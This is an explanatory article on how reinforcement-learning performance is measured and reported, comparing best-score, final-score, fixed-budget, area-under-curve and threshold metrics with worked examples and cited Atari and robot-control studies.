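# Best score or sample efficiency: how reinforcement-learning results are reported, and what each metric hides

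## How a learning agent's performance is scored

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trying actions and collecting rewards. Researchers use it to train programs that play video games, control robots and, more recently, reason in language. A reinforcement-learning program generates its own examples as it goes, rather than working from a fixed collection as a program that learns to label photographs does, so what it sees next depends on what it has already learned. This makes its performance hard to summarize. One researcher may report how well the program plays at its best and another how little practice it needed, while a funder may care mostly about the cost of computing. The ranking of two methods can change depending on which of these a paper reports.

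### Steps, episodes and learning curves

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), the paper behind a toolkit of practice tasks, describes the usual arrangement. The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on (a game, a simulated robot) is the *environment*. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. One exchange is an *environment step*, or sample. An *episode* is a series of steps from a starting position to a natural end, such as the loss of the last life in a game.

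The *score* of an episode, which the technical literature calls the return, is the sum of its rewards over its $T$ steps:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Most methods train the agent to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that published scores on Atari video games leave out the discount, so they measure something slightly different from what the agent was trained to maximise.

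A *controller*, or policy, is the rule that chooses an action in each situation. It may be a hand-written program or a trained neural network. The environment, the controller or both are usually somewhat random, so a controller's score normally means its average score over many episodes.

A *run* is one complete training of a method from one random seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices. During the run, the experimenter saves copies of the controller, called *checkpoints*, and measures how well each one performs. The *learning curve* plots those scores against the experience, computation or time used so far.

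The points on that curve can come from separate tests or from the training episodes themselves, and the two methods measure different things. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (de la Cruz, Du and Taylor, 2018) tested the current controller after every million training steps, for 125,000 steps at a time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) instead averaged the last 100 episodes that the agent played while training. Exploratory actions that go badly during training lower the score under the second method, but they don't count against the agent in separate tests. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) warns that the two kinds of curve can look much the same, although they belong to different problems.

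### A finished controller and the method that made it

A score can describe a trained policy or the algorithm that produced it, and results tables don't always make clear which. Castro defines a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a process that interacts with an environment and produces a policy. Researchers can save, copy and retest a single policy, but to score the algorithm they have to run the whole process more than once.

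Patterson and colleagues compare training runs to rats in a maze. One rat's time describes only that rat. To describe the subspecies, a researcher has to time many rats, because they differ at birth and in what happens to them afterwards. Runs differ in much the same way, because the network starts from random weights and each agent meets its own stream of experience. Suppose one run in twenty produces a controller that scores 95 and the other nineteen stall at 40. Anyone who just needs a controller can use the one that scores 95, but the method's average is 42.75, and a person who trains it once will probably get 40.

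The recipe also includes its settings, such as how far each learning update moves the network's weights. Patterson and colleagues reserve the term "fully-specified algorithm" for a method with every setting filled in. Finding good settings takes separate trial runs, and the experience and computation used in those runs make up the *tuning budget*, which a learning curve does not normally include.

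### Five ways to summarise a curve

Let $m_k$ be the score of the $k$-th checkpoint, measured after $t_k$ environment steps, and let the run have $K$ checkpoints.

The **best-achieved score** is the highest point:

$$m_{\text{best}} = \max_k m_k$$

If there are several runs, the maximum may also be taken across all of them. Each $m_k$ is a noisy measurement, so picking the largest tends to pick the luckiest. Machado and colleagues therefore recommend testing the chosen checkpoint again, independently, before reporting its score. Smoothing is another precaution. *Beyond Solvability* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, defines the best accuracy as the highest average over any five consecutive evaluations, so a single unusually high result can't determine it alone.

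The **final score** is $m_K$ or, more often, an average over the last stretch of training. It is easy to confuse with *asymptotic performance*, the level at which the learning curve flattens out, but the two agree only if the curve has flattened by the time training stops.

The **fixed-budget score** is the score when a stated allowance $b$ has run out:

$$m(b) = m_k \quad \text{for the last checkpoint with } t_k \le b$$

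Agents can also be compared by their scores after the same allowance of steps, hours or computation. The Atari 100k benchmark, for instance, gives an agent 100,000 environment steps in each of 26 games. A final score is also measured after some amount of training, but here the experimenter has to choose and state an allowance that applies to every method.

The **area under the learning curve** adds up the score over the whole of training. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formula, which joins neighbouring checkpoints with straight lines and sums the areas of the strips underneath:

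$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{k=2}^{K} (t_k - t_{k-1})\,(m_{k-1} + m_k)$$

The area under the learning curve has an odd unit, points times steps. *AltNet* (2025) divides it by the length of training, which gives the average score during training. This doesn't change the ranking if all runs have the same length.

**Steps to threshold** turns the question round. It fixes a score $\tau$ and asks how much experience the agent needed to get there:

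$$T_\tau = \min\{t_k : m_k \ge \tau\}$$

Researchers have to choose the threshold $\tau$. Brockman and colleagues suggest, as one option, 90% of what a very heavily trained agent can achieve. *Beyond Solvability* uses the rival method's best score. Some runs never reach the threshold. Bista records these as infinite, whereas *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) counts them as having taken the full length of the run. The second convention keeps averages finite, but it gives a failed run the same value as one that succeeded on the last step. A lucky early crossing makes an agent look quick before it has learned much. Patterson and colleagues suggest requiring about three measurements in a row above the threshold, though they acknowledge that the number three has no theory behind it.

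*Sample efficiency* means how little experience a method needs to reach a given score. Steps to threshold measures it directly. A fixed-budget score measures it indirectly, as the score reached after a set amount of experience. The area under the learning curve reflects both sample efficiency and the agent's eventual score.

### What goes on the horizontal axis

The formulas for the fixed-budget score, the area under the curve and the threshold all contain $t$, and $t$ need not count steps.

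Papers also differ in what they count as a step. An Atari agent usually chooses an action once every four video frames, and the emulator repeats that action in between. A training length of 200 million frames, common in Atari research, is therefore 50 million environment steps, or about 38 days of play at normal speed. The difference is harder to notice in robot simulators. The timing runs in *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) lasted 200,000 "environment steps", but the simulator carried out each action twice, so the agent made only 100,000 decisions. A reader comparing two step counts therefore needs to know whether both count decisions.

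Measuring training by the number of episodes is riskier because better players survive longer in many games. Machado and colleagues note that an agent that learns early therefore collects more experience from the same number of episodes, which widens its lead.

A *learning update* is one adjustment to the network during training. A method can make many updates from the same stored experience, and its *replay ratio* is the number of updates per environment step. Two methods with equal step counts can therefore require very different amounts of *computation*, which is measured in arithmetic operations or in hours on a stated processor.

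*Elapsed time* is what the person waiting notices. *FlashSAC* (2026), a paper on robot control, splits it in two:

$$\text{elapsed time} = \text{interaction time} + \text{update time}$$

Interaction time covers running the simulator and handling the stored experience, and *FlashSAC* treats it as the same for every learning method in a given environment. Update time covers choosing actions and adjusting the network, so it depends on the method. Separating the two shows where time can be saved. If interaction takes nine hours of a ten-hour run, a method that halves update time saves thirty minutes. Both times depend on the hardware, so *FlashSAC* compares methods on identical machines.

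Some of an agent's drawbacks appear only after training. Bista includes one of these, the time a controller takes to choose an action. A tenth of a second may be fine for rerouting network traffic every five seconds, but it is too long for a radio scheduler that must act within a millisecond.

### Putting different games on one scale

The vertical axis has a units problem too. A score of 400 is superb in one Atari game and dismal in another, so researchers rescale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning (2015)* contains the standard formula for the *human-normalised score*:

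$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Random play gets 0 and the reference human gets 1. A negative value means that the agent did worse than pressing buttons at random.

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores for Breakout of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human. An agent that scores 59.3 gets a normalized score of $(59.3 - 1.7)/(30.5 - 1.7) = 2.0$, twice the human's margin over random play. In Pong, the reference scores are −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human. The maximum Pong score is 21, so perfect play has a normalized score of only about 1.18, while a Breakout score of 400 normalizes to 13.8.

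Castro explains that "human" refers only to the test gamer in a 2015 study of Atari play. The reference scores also change with the test procedure. When episodes start from positions taken from a human's game, the Breakout reference scores become 1.6 and 27.9, and the same 59.3 points give a normalized score of 2.19.

### Two agents, five checkpoints

Here is an invented case. Agents A and B each train once for 5 million environment steps, with a checkpoint every million.

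| Steps (millions) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 60 | 70 | 72 | 70 |
| Agent B | 5 | 15 | 40 | 95 | 60 |

B has the higher best score, 95 to A's 72. If the threshold is 90, B reaches it at 4 million steps and A never does.

A has the higher final score, 70 to 60, and the higher average over the five checkpoints, 58.4 to 43. A also has the larger area under the curve by the trapezoid formula, 247 to 182.5. Dividing these areas by the 4 million steps between the first and last checkpoints gives averages of 61.75 and about 45.6. These differ slightly from the checkpoint averages because the formula covers only the stretch from 1 to 5 million steps and gives the two end points half weight. A passes the threshold of 50 at 2 million steps and B at 4 million.

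Which agent wins a fixed-budget comparison depends on the budget. A leads at 1, 2, 3 and 5 million steps, and B leads at 4 million.

Some of these results depend on small choices in the definitions. If the final score is the average of the last two checkpoints, B wins after all, 77.5 to 71. If the best score is averaged over three consecutive checkpoints, B's spike is reduced to 65 and A wins with 70.7. If an agent must stay above 50 for three measurements in a row, A still passes, but B fails because its training ends after two.

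The comparison also depends on running time. If A needs ten hours per million steps, perhaps because it makes many learning updates for each step, and B needs one hour, then A reaches 50 after 20 hours and B after 4. B also finishes its whole run before A gets to its first checkpoint. In a simulator that costs nothing to run, B is the quicker way to a score of 50. On a physical robot that wears out as it practises, B's extra 2 million steps might matter more than the 16 hours it saves.

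The measures disagree because each one answers a different question:

| Measure | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-achieved score | 72 | 95 | How good a controller has this method ever produced? |
| Final score | 70 | 60 | How good is the controller when training stops? |
| Fixed-budget score, at 2 million steps | 60 | 15 | How good a controller does this much experience buy? |
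| Average over training | 58.4 | 43 | How well does the agent do while it is still learning? |
| Steps to reach 50 | 2 million | 4 million | How much experience does it take to become good enough? |
| Hours to reach 50 | 20 | 4 | How long does someone have to wait for that? |

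## Reporting the best controller found

Agent B in the invented example peaked at 95 and then fell to 60. Whether the fall matters depends on what happens after training. If an engineer saved the checkpoint at 4 million steps, the controller that scored 95 is still available, whatever the agent did in its fifth million steps. Researchers who report the best-achieved score usually have a case like this in mind. They treat training as a search for a good controller and judge it by the best one found.

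### The case for the ceiling

The argument for reporting the best controller is strongest when somebody will use it many times without further learning, because the buyer pays for training only once. A jagged learning curve doesn't affect how well the finished controller works. Suppose a controller for a parcel-sorting machine costs $50,000 more to train than its rival but saves a cent per parcel. It recovers the extra cost after 5 million parcels and keeps saving money after that.

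A best score can also prove what is possible. If one controller clears a game's hardest level, then a program with those inputs and actions can clear it, however much searching it took to find the controller. An average can't prove this because it may hide one outstanding run among many poor ones. The same reasoning applies to Tetris records.

Theorists have a matching goal, which they usually introduce with the *bandit problem*. A learner repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which pays a random reward with an unknown mean. Let $\mu^*$ be the highest mean and $I_t$ the option tried on trial $t$. The *cumulative regret* after $n$ trials adds up everything the learner lost by not choosing the best option every time:

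$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - \mu_{I_t})$$

The *simple regret* ignores those losses. After $n$ trials the learner names one option, $J_n$, and only the quality of that choice counts:

$$r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}$$

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz proved in 2009 that a learner with smaller cumulative regret has to risk larger simple regret. A learner that keeps its running losses low seldom tries options that look inferior, so it collects little evidence about whether they are. A method built to find a good controller may therefore perform badly while it searches, and a metric that penalizes this is the wrong one for judging it.

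*Best-policy identification* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. The learner must output a controller whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$, in as few steps as it can.

Published best scores match this theory only in part. Simple regret is defined for a stated $n$, and best-policy identification counts steps, so both account for the amount of search. Both also score the option the learner *names* by its true mean, so a learner gets no credit for trying the best option if it fails to recognise it.

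### Keeping the best checkpoint

The best-known example of this practice is the deep Q-network (DQN), a 2015 DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image. According to Machado and colleagues, the DQN team trained each agent for a fixed period and tested it regularly during training. Afterward, they ran the best policy found for more episodes with learning switched off. Many later papers copied this procedure.

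In *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nair and colleagues (2015) spread DQN's training over 100 parallel learners. They trained their system five times on each game, kept the best network from each run, tested it again on 30 episodes and averaged the five results. Because they selected only within each run, a game on which three of the five runs failed would still show a poor average. They also tested from 100 positions taken from a professional player's games. Their system beat the original DQN on 31 of the 49 games in the ordinary test and on 41 from the human positions, so the result of even a separate retest depends on where the episodes start.

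Deshpande and Fleisig (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, defend reporting the maximum score. They trained agents on text adventure games about cooking, and gave some of them a small extra reward when the game's text sounded encouraging. For each agent they reported the sum of its scores over 20 rounds of training and its highest score in any round. Their plain agent had a sum of 24.7 and a maximum of 3.0, and their best variant had 33.0 and 5.0. They prefer the maximum because an agent that peaks only at the end of training may have a low sum. The argument is a good one against the sum, but it doesn't favour the maximum over the final score, which also gives full credit to an agent that peaks late.

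Simulated robot control supplies a case in which one paper printed both kinds of number. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, introduced a method called TD3, an improvement on an older one called DDPG. Their main results table gives the "max average return" from ten runs of 1 million steps, with a test of ten episodes every 5,000 steps. The maximum therefore comes from 200 tests. A later table, on what each part of TD3 contributes, gives the average of the last ten tests instead. TD3 appears in both tables, and so, going by its description, does a version of DDPG that has TD3's network and settings but none of its new ideas:

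| Task | TD3, best | TD3, last ten tests | Re-tuned DDPG, best | Re-tuned DDPG, last ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,637 | 9,533 | 8,577 | 8,401 |
| Hopper | 3,564 | 3,305 | 1,860 | 1,062 |
| Walker2d | 4,683 | 4,565 | 3,098 | 2,362 |
| Ant | 4,372 | 4,185 | 889 | 564 |

TD3's best scores are 1% to 8% higher than its scores late in training. Re-tuned DDPG's are 2% higher on HalfCheetah, but 31% higher on Walker2d, 58% on Ant and 75% on Hopper. Reporting the maximum therefore helped re-tuned DDPG more than TD3, the paper's own method. On Hopper, TD3 scores 1.9 times as much as re-tuned DDPG by the best test and 3.1 times as much by the last ten tests.

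These two tables also show what can go wrong when numbers from different papers are copied into one comparison. TD3 without the component that counters over-optimistic value estimates averaged 1,837 on Hopper over the last ten tests, far ahead of re-tuned DDPG's 1,062 on the same measure. Compared with DDPG's best score of 1,860, however, it looks slightly worse. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found this mistake in published papers in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). Some papers on the Atari 100k benchmark had reported maximum scores and others final scores, and switching between the two changed a method's score by more than the differences the papers reported.

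### How much of a maximum is luck

Some of the gap between a best score and one from late in training is a real decline in performance. The rest comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores, and its likely size is easy to estimate.

Suppose that $n$ checkpoints are all equally good, with true score $\mu$. Each test gives $M_k = \mu + s Z_k$, where $s$ is the typical error of a test and the $Z_k$ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The highest measured score is then, on average,

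$$E\left[\max_k M_k\right] = \mu + s\,c_n, \qquad c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal, and $c_n$ is simply the average of the largest of $n$ draws from it. For a true score of 1,000 and a test error of 50:

| Checkpoints tested | $c_n$ | Average reported best |
|---|---|---|
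| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1,058 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1,093 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1,125 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1,137 |

Nothing improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The extra 125 points in the fourth row come entirely from testing a hundred times.

If the scores of single episodes have standard deviation $\sigma$ and each test averages $m$ episodes, then $s = \sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Using four times as many episodes per test halves the bias, while going from 5 checkpoints to 100 roughly doubles it. The bias is therefore largest when tests are frequent and short. With the same testing schedule, it is also larger for a method whose episode scores vary more.

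In real runs the checkpoints are not equally good, which makes the bias smaller, because a checkpoint that is clearly better than the rest will usually score highest even without luck. With independent normal errors, the average maximum exceeds the best checkpoint's true score by at most $s\,c_n$. The formula also fails near a hard limit, such as the 21 points that end a game of Pong, because no score can exceed it.

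The order of averaging and taking the maximum also matters. Averaging ten runs and then taking the highest point of the average curve cuts the noise by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten, while taking each run's maximum and then averaging keeps the whole bias. The caption of the TD3 table doesn't specify which order was used.

### Testing the winner again

The independent second test that Machado and colleagues recommend removes this bias. Let $J$ be the checkpoint that won the first round and $f_J$ its true score. The new test gives $f_J + e'$, and the fresh error $e'$ had no part in choosing $J$. Its average is zero whichever checkpoint won, so

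$$E\left[M'_J \mid J\right] = f_J$$

In the example with equal checkpoints, the second test averages 1,000 whether the experimenter chose from five checkpoints or two hundred. The experimenter has to discard the original score, because averaging it with the new one would bring back half of the bias.

A retested score is accurate on average for the chosen controller, but that controller may not have been the best one available. Take two checkpoints with true scores of 1,000 and 1,050, again with a test error of 50. The first round picks the better one 76% of the time. The winner's original score averages 1,060, which is above both true scores, and its retested score averages 1,038. The 12-point shortfall from 1,050 is the simple regret, the average loss from sometimes choosing the worse checkpoint. So a raw maximum tends to overstate the true score of a run's best checkpoint, and a proper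 retest of the winner tends to understate it slightly.

The retest also needs to vary whatever will vary in use. The original Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same game, and retesting a memorised sequence would reproduce its score exactly. Machado and colleagues exploited this with the Brute, a program that records the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one, with occasional random departures. On Asterix it averaged 6,909 against DQN's 3,501. They then trained both on an emulator that repeated the previous action a quarter of the time instead of executing the new one. DQN's average was 3,123 there, but the Brute's was only 308.

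Testing also uses experience. A HalfCheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps, so 200 tests of ten episodes each take 2 million steps, twice the training experience in the TD3 runs. Learning curves don't normally count those steps, which is reasonable if the tests are used only to plot the curve. But if they are also used to choose the controller, they are part of the search for it. On a physical robot, the tests could triple the number of steps the robot has to run.

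A reader who sees only the best score can't tell how long the controller took to find, how many other runs failed, or whether the method kept its gains, even after a perfect second test of the controller. The last omission is Machado and colleagues' main objection to reporting the best score.

### How well do experimenters choose?

Simple regret depends on recognising a good controller, but until recently hardly anyone had checked how well the usual rules do this. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They trained it from 30 random seeds on each of seven standard control tasks, for a total of 210 runs. Two of the tasks were fairly simple (a lunar lander and a two-legged walker), and the other five used MuJoCo,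 a more detailed physics simulator.

To find out how good each controller really was, they tested every one that a run produced from the same 500 starting states. This is far more testing than anyone does in practice. It cuts the error to a tenth of that of a five-episode test, so the luck in their "true" maximum should be small. They then compared three rules for choosing the controller to keep:

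- *Last* keeps whatever exists when training stops. The popular software library Stable-Baselines3 does this unless told otherwise.
- *Train* keeps the controller with the best average over recent training episodes, 50 of them in this study.
- *Validation* runs separate test episodes, five at a time here, and keeps the controller that did best. The authors spaced the tests so that they cost about 20% as much as the learning.

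Three measures describe the outcome, each between 0 and 1. *Degradation* is how far the current controller has slipped from the best one so far, relative to the run's average:

$$\delta = \frac{f_{\text{best}} - f_{\text{last}}}{f_{\text{best}} - \min(f_{\text{last}},\, f_{\text{mean}})}$$

It is 0 if the latest controller is the best yet, and 1 if it has dropped to the run's average or below. *Selection accuracy* places the chosen controller between the worst and the best that the run produced:

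$$\alpha = \frac{f_{\text{chosen}} - f_{\text{worst}}}{f_{\text{best}} - f_{\text{worst}}}$$

The comparison was harder for *validation*, because its choice was compared with the best controller that the run would have reached if the testing time had been spent on more learning. *Selection efficiency* is the fraction of the run that had passed when it first produced a controller at least as good as the chosen one. A value of 0.6 means that the last 40% of the run did not improve the controller that the experimenter ended up with.

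If the checkpoint scores of agents A and B are treated as exact, B has a degradation of 0.67, an accuracy of 0.61 and an efficiency of 0.8 under the *last* rule. A has a degradation of 0.15 and an accuracy of 0.96, but its efficiency is 0.6 because its final score of 70 is the same as its score at 3 million steps. Choosing A's checkpoint with a score of 72 instead would raise its efficiency to 0.8, although the score is only two points higher. Efficiency can therefore change a lot on a flat stretch of the curve, even when the score barely changes.

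Echevarrieta and colleagues found moderate degradation on most tasks. The median degradation was 0.02 for the lunar lander, 0.10 for the simple walker, 0.30 for Ant, 0.32 for HalfCheetah and 0.44 for Walker2d. In a typical Walker2d measurement, the latest controller had lost 44% of the distance between the run's average and its best.

They split each run into an early stage, a learning stage and a stage where the curve had flattened, which gave 21 combinations of task and stage. The table counts those in which the median was 0.75 or higher:

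| Rule | High accuracy | High efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| *Last* | 20 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| *Train* | 20 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| *Validation* | 21 of 21 | 19 of 21 |

The rules differ little in accuracy, but 0.75 is a lenient standard because the scale starts at the worst controller in the run, which is often close to random. If a run climbs from 0 to 3,000, a rule that picks a controller scoring 2,250 gets 0.75. The rules differ much more in the efficiency column, although part of that difference doesn't come from bad choices. Hopper's curve flattened, on average, 31% of the way through the run, so even when the last controller was good, a much earlier one was often just as good.

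Comparing the rules directly gives a sharper picture. *Validation* picked a better controller than either rival in about 66% of comparisons, with ties in another 8%. Its advantage grew with degradation. Leaving out ties:

| Degradation | *Validation* beats *last* | *Validation* beats *train* | *Train* beats *last* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 66% | 75% | 44% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% | 88% | 61% |
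| Above 0.75 | 100% | 92% | 80% |

The first column partly follows from the definitions, since high degradation means the last controller is poor. The comparison with *train* is more informative. Training scores require no extra testing, but they mix episodes from several successive controllers and include the agent's random exploratory actions. A plot of these scores against the 500-state results showed that the training scores were too smooth and often showed a drop in performance late or not at all.

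Testing each controller on five episodes worked much better, giving nearly the same ranking as testing on 500. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.84 for the lunar lander to 0.98 for Hopper. It helped that every controller faced the same five starting states, so none benefited from an easier start. Stable-Baselines3 loses this advantage by default because it draws new starting states for each test.

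The study has its own selection problem, though probably a small one. The authors chose the settings for *validation* from 24 combinations and those for *train* from six, in both cases by accuracy on the same runs they then used to compare the rules. Accuracy varied little among the better settings, so this is unlikely to explain the result. A larger limitation is that they tested only PPO. Methods that learn from stored experience, such as TD3, may make many more updates per environment step, and nobody yet knows whether the same testing budget would work as well for them.

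On tasks like Walker2d, the final score can be well below what a run achieved, because the software discarded a good controller. This matters because researchers who distrust maxima often treat the final score as the honest alternative. A low final score is still an accurate report of what people get if they use the library's default. As the 66% in the first row implies, *last* also won a third of the untied comparisons when degradation was low, so there may be little reason to run the extra tests on a steady task.

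### The best of several runs

So far, the choice has been among controllers from one run. An experimenter can also train many times and report the best run, and retesting doesn't correct for this. Suppose the controllers from different runs have true scores that average 1,000, with a standard deviation of 200. By the same formula as before, the best of ten runs has a true score of about 1,308 on average. Retesting that controller will give about the same score, because the controller really is that good. The score is misleading only if it is used to predict the result of a single run.

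Henderson, Islam and colleagues warned in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018) that some papers reported only the top few of several runs. They trained one method ten times on one task, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average curves differed enough to look like results from two different methods. Deliberately picking the top five runs can skew results much more than this arbitrary split did.

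Training many times and keeping the best result is still a sensible way to get a controller, and it can be done with less computation than finishing every run. *Successive halving* starts many runs, drops the worse half after a while, gives the rest more time and repeats this until one is left. In a preliminary experiment, Echevarrieta and colleagues applied it to their 30 runs on each task. When they judged runs by the *last* or *train* rule, the procedure used more of its computation on poor runs than it would have with perfect information. On Walker2d, the controllers it picked had a median accuracy below 0.75. With their compute-limited *validation* rule, the accuracy stayed high on every task.

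Whatever the procedure, a paper should report the number of runs next to the score. In the earlier example, one run in twenty reached 95. At that rate, ten runs give a 40% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.95^{10}$), and reaching a 90% chance takes 45 runs. If each run lasts 5 million steps, a paper could truthfully report a score of 95 after 5 million steps, but anyone who wanted a 90% chance of getting such a controller would have to plan for 225 million.

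## Scoring progress within a fixed amount of experience

Running 225 million steps may be practical in a simulator, but a physical robot that takes ten actions a second would need more than eight months of non-stop operation to complete them, and would wear out parts on the way. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) gives the usual reasons for limiting experience: collecting it can be costly, risky or slow. Researchers who share these concerns judge a method by its learning curve, or by the score it reaches within a set number of steps.

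Cost is only one argument for scoring agents within a fixed amount of experience. Many reinforcement-learning researchers want an agent that keeps improving as it acts, with no separate training period whose failures they can ignore. A fixed budget also makes it possible to compare methods. If one method scores 400 after 10 million steps and another scores 500 after 10 billion, the scores alone don't show which learns better.

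The budget should count steps, because counting episodes can favour an agent that explores slowly as well as one that plays well. Patterson and colleagues imagine one agent that spends 9,999 steps mapping a maze in its first episode, while another finds the goal after 100. In the second episode, the first agent may seem to learn much faster, but it has had about a hundred times as much experience.

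### What theorists count

*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) reviewed the available measures of learning and found problems with most of them. A proof that an agent will eventually behave optimally is reassuring but useless in practice, since an agent that quickly reaches 99% of the optimum may be preferable to one that reaches the optimum very slowly. Measuring how quickly an agent reaches a given level of performance, or how well it performs after a given time, is more practical, but somebody has to choose the level or the time.

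Learning speed also leaves out what the agent loses while it learns. Suppose two delivery robots can each earn at most $100 a day. The first experiments boldly and loses $20 a day for ten days, then earns $100 a day. The second earns $60 a day for twenty days before it reaches $100. The first robot learns in half the time, but after 100 days it has earned $8,800, compared with $9,200 for the second.

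Kaelbling and colleagues therefore preferred *regret*, the reward an agent gives up by having to learn instead of behaving optimally from the start. The robots' regrets are $1,200 and $800. This is the cumulative regret of the bandit problem, extended to tasks in which one action affects what happens next. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it for a learner $\pi$ over $m$ steps as

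$$R_m(\pi) = \sup_{\pi'} E_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right]$$

The first term is the highest expected total reward of any policy over $m$ steps, and the second is the learner's expected total reward. According to *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a good learner has *sublinear* regret, meaning its total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if the regret is $10\sqrt{m}$, the average regret per step is 1 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 10,000.

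No learner can guarantee this in every environment. If a wrong move can trap the agent permanently, the agent may keep losing reward at the same rate forever. Games and simulators mostly avoid the problem by starting a new episode, but a robot that falls down the stairs may need repairs before it can try again.

Among the practical metrics, the area under the learning curve comes closest to regret. Suppose that all episodes have the same length, that the agent plays $N$ of them while training, and that the best possible policy averages $G^*$ per episode. If the agent's average training score is $\bar{G}$, then its shortfall is

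$$N\,(G^* - \bar{G})$$

The average of this shortfall over many runs is the regret. Ranking methods by their average score during training, which Patterson and colleagues call the return rate, therefore gives the same order as ranking them by regret, and it doesn't require knowing $G^*$. The two rankings can differ if the scores come from separate tests, because those tests leave out the reward lost to exploration during training.

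The theorists' other main measure, *sample complexity*, is the number of steps that best-policy identification tries to keep small. It comes from a framework called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". If $f_n$ is the true score of the controller learned after $n$ steps and $f^*$ is the best possible score, then the sample complexity is

$$N(\varepsilon, \delta) = \min\{\,n : P(f^* - f_n \le \varepsilon) \ge 1 - \delta\,\}$$

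This closely resembles steps to threshold, with the threshold at $f^* - \varepsilon$. The $\delta$ is the share of runs that may fail. A paper that averages the number of steps over its runs drops $\delta$, but it could keep it by reporting the number of steps by which nine runs in ten had passed the threshold. Theorists also usually want a bound that holds for every problem in some class, whereas a benchmark covers only its own tasks.

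PAC theory divides an agent's life into a learning period, in which mistakes don't count, and a performance period, in which they do. A fixed-budget score makes the same division when it comes from a separate test. Kaelbling and colleagues thought this division was usually inappropriate for an agent with a long life in a complicated environment.

### Scoring Atari agents while they learn

Machado and colleagues took a similar view in their 2017 review of Atari research. They objected to three of the ways papers were summarizing the learning curve.

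In the first Atari benchmark, agents trained for a fixed period and were then tested with learning switched off. An agent could play badly throughout training and still score well on the test, as long as it had gathered useful information. The test score also doesn't show how quickly the agent learned. Testing the best checkpoint has both faults and also hides whether the agent kept its gains.

For the game Centipede, Machado and colleagues plotted DQN's learning curves beside those of Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, a simpler method that estimates an action's value as a weighted sum of hand-designed features of the screen. This linear method reached a high score early and then collapsed. DQN's best score was much lower, but its performance was steadier, despite some setbacks. A table of best scores would show the linear method clearly ahead but omit its collapse.

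Stadie, Levine and Abbeel proposed the area under the learning curve as a metric in 2015. Brief spikes add little area, but the linear method is also far ahead in Centipede on this metric. The area depends on the scores but not their order. An agent that scores 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 at five evenly spaced checkpoints has the same area, and the same best score, as one that scores 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20.

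Whether that is a fault depends on what the scores are for. If the scores were money earned during learning, both agents earned the same amount, and the area is the right measure. Machado and colleagues treated continual improvement as the goal, so for them the second agent was clearly worse. Someone who only wanted a program to play Centipede could save the linear method's early checkpoint and ignore its later performance.

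"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" proposed reporting the average score over the last $k$ training episodes, at the end of training and preferably at earlier points too. Its own benchmark used the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. In Centipede, an early average might be taken near the linear method's peak, but a later one would show the drop in score. Other researchers could also compare their agents with the benchmark at 10 million frames, using a twentieth of the experience needed to reach 200 million. Four points can still miss a collapse and recovery between them, but the full learning curves were also public.

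One objection to training scores is that they penalise exploration. The bandit theorem implies that an agent may need to explore to learn a good controller.

In *Dopamine*, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) measured how much training and test scores differ in Atari. They used their own software package to train DQN and some of its successors, which explore by occasionally taking a random action. They alternated training with test phases in which learning stopped, averaged five runs, and found very little difference between the two scores. They concluded that training curves were enough.

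But their settings made a small gap likely. After an initial period, their agents acted at random 1% of the time in training and 0.1% in tests. An Atari agent makes about 15 decisions per second, so 1% means one random action about every seven seconds. The original DQN acted at random 10% of the time in training, or about once every two-thirds of a second, so the gap could be larger there. Machado and colleagues also noted that Atari agents tend to do better with a few random actions than with none. An agent that spent its first few hours only exploring would still get a poor early score, and it would also perform poorly during those hours on a real job.

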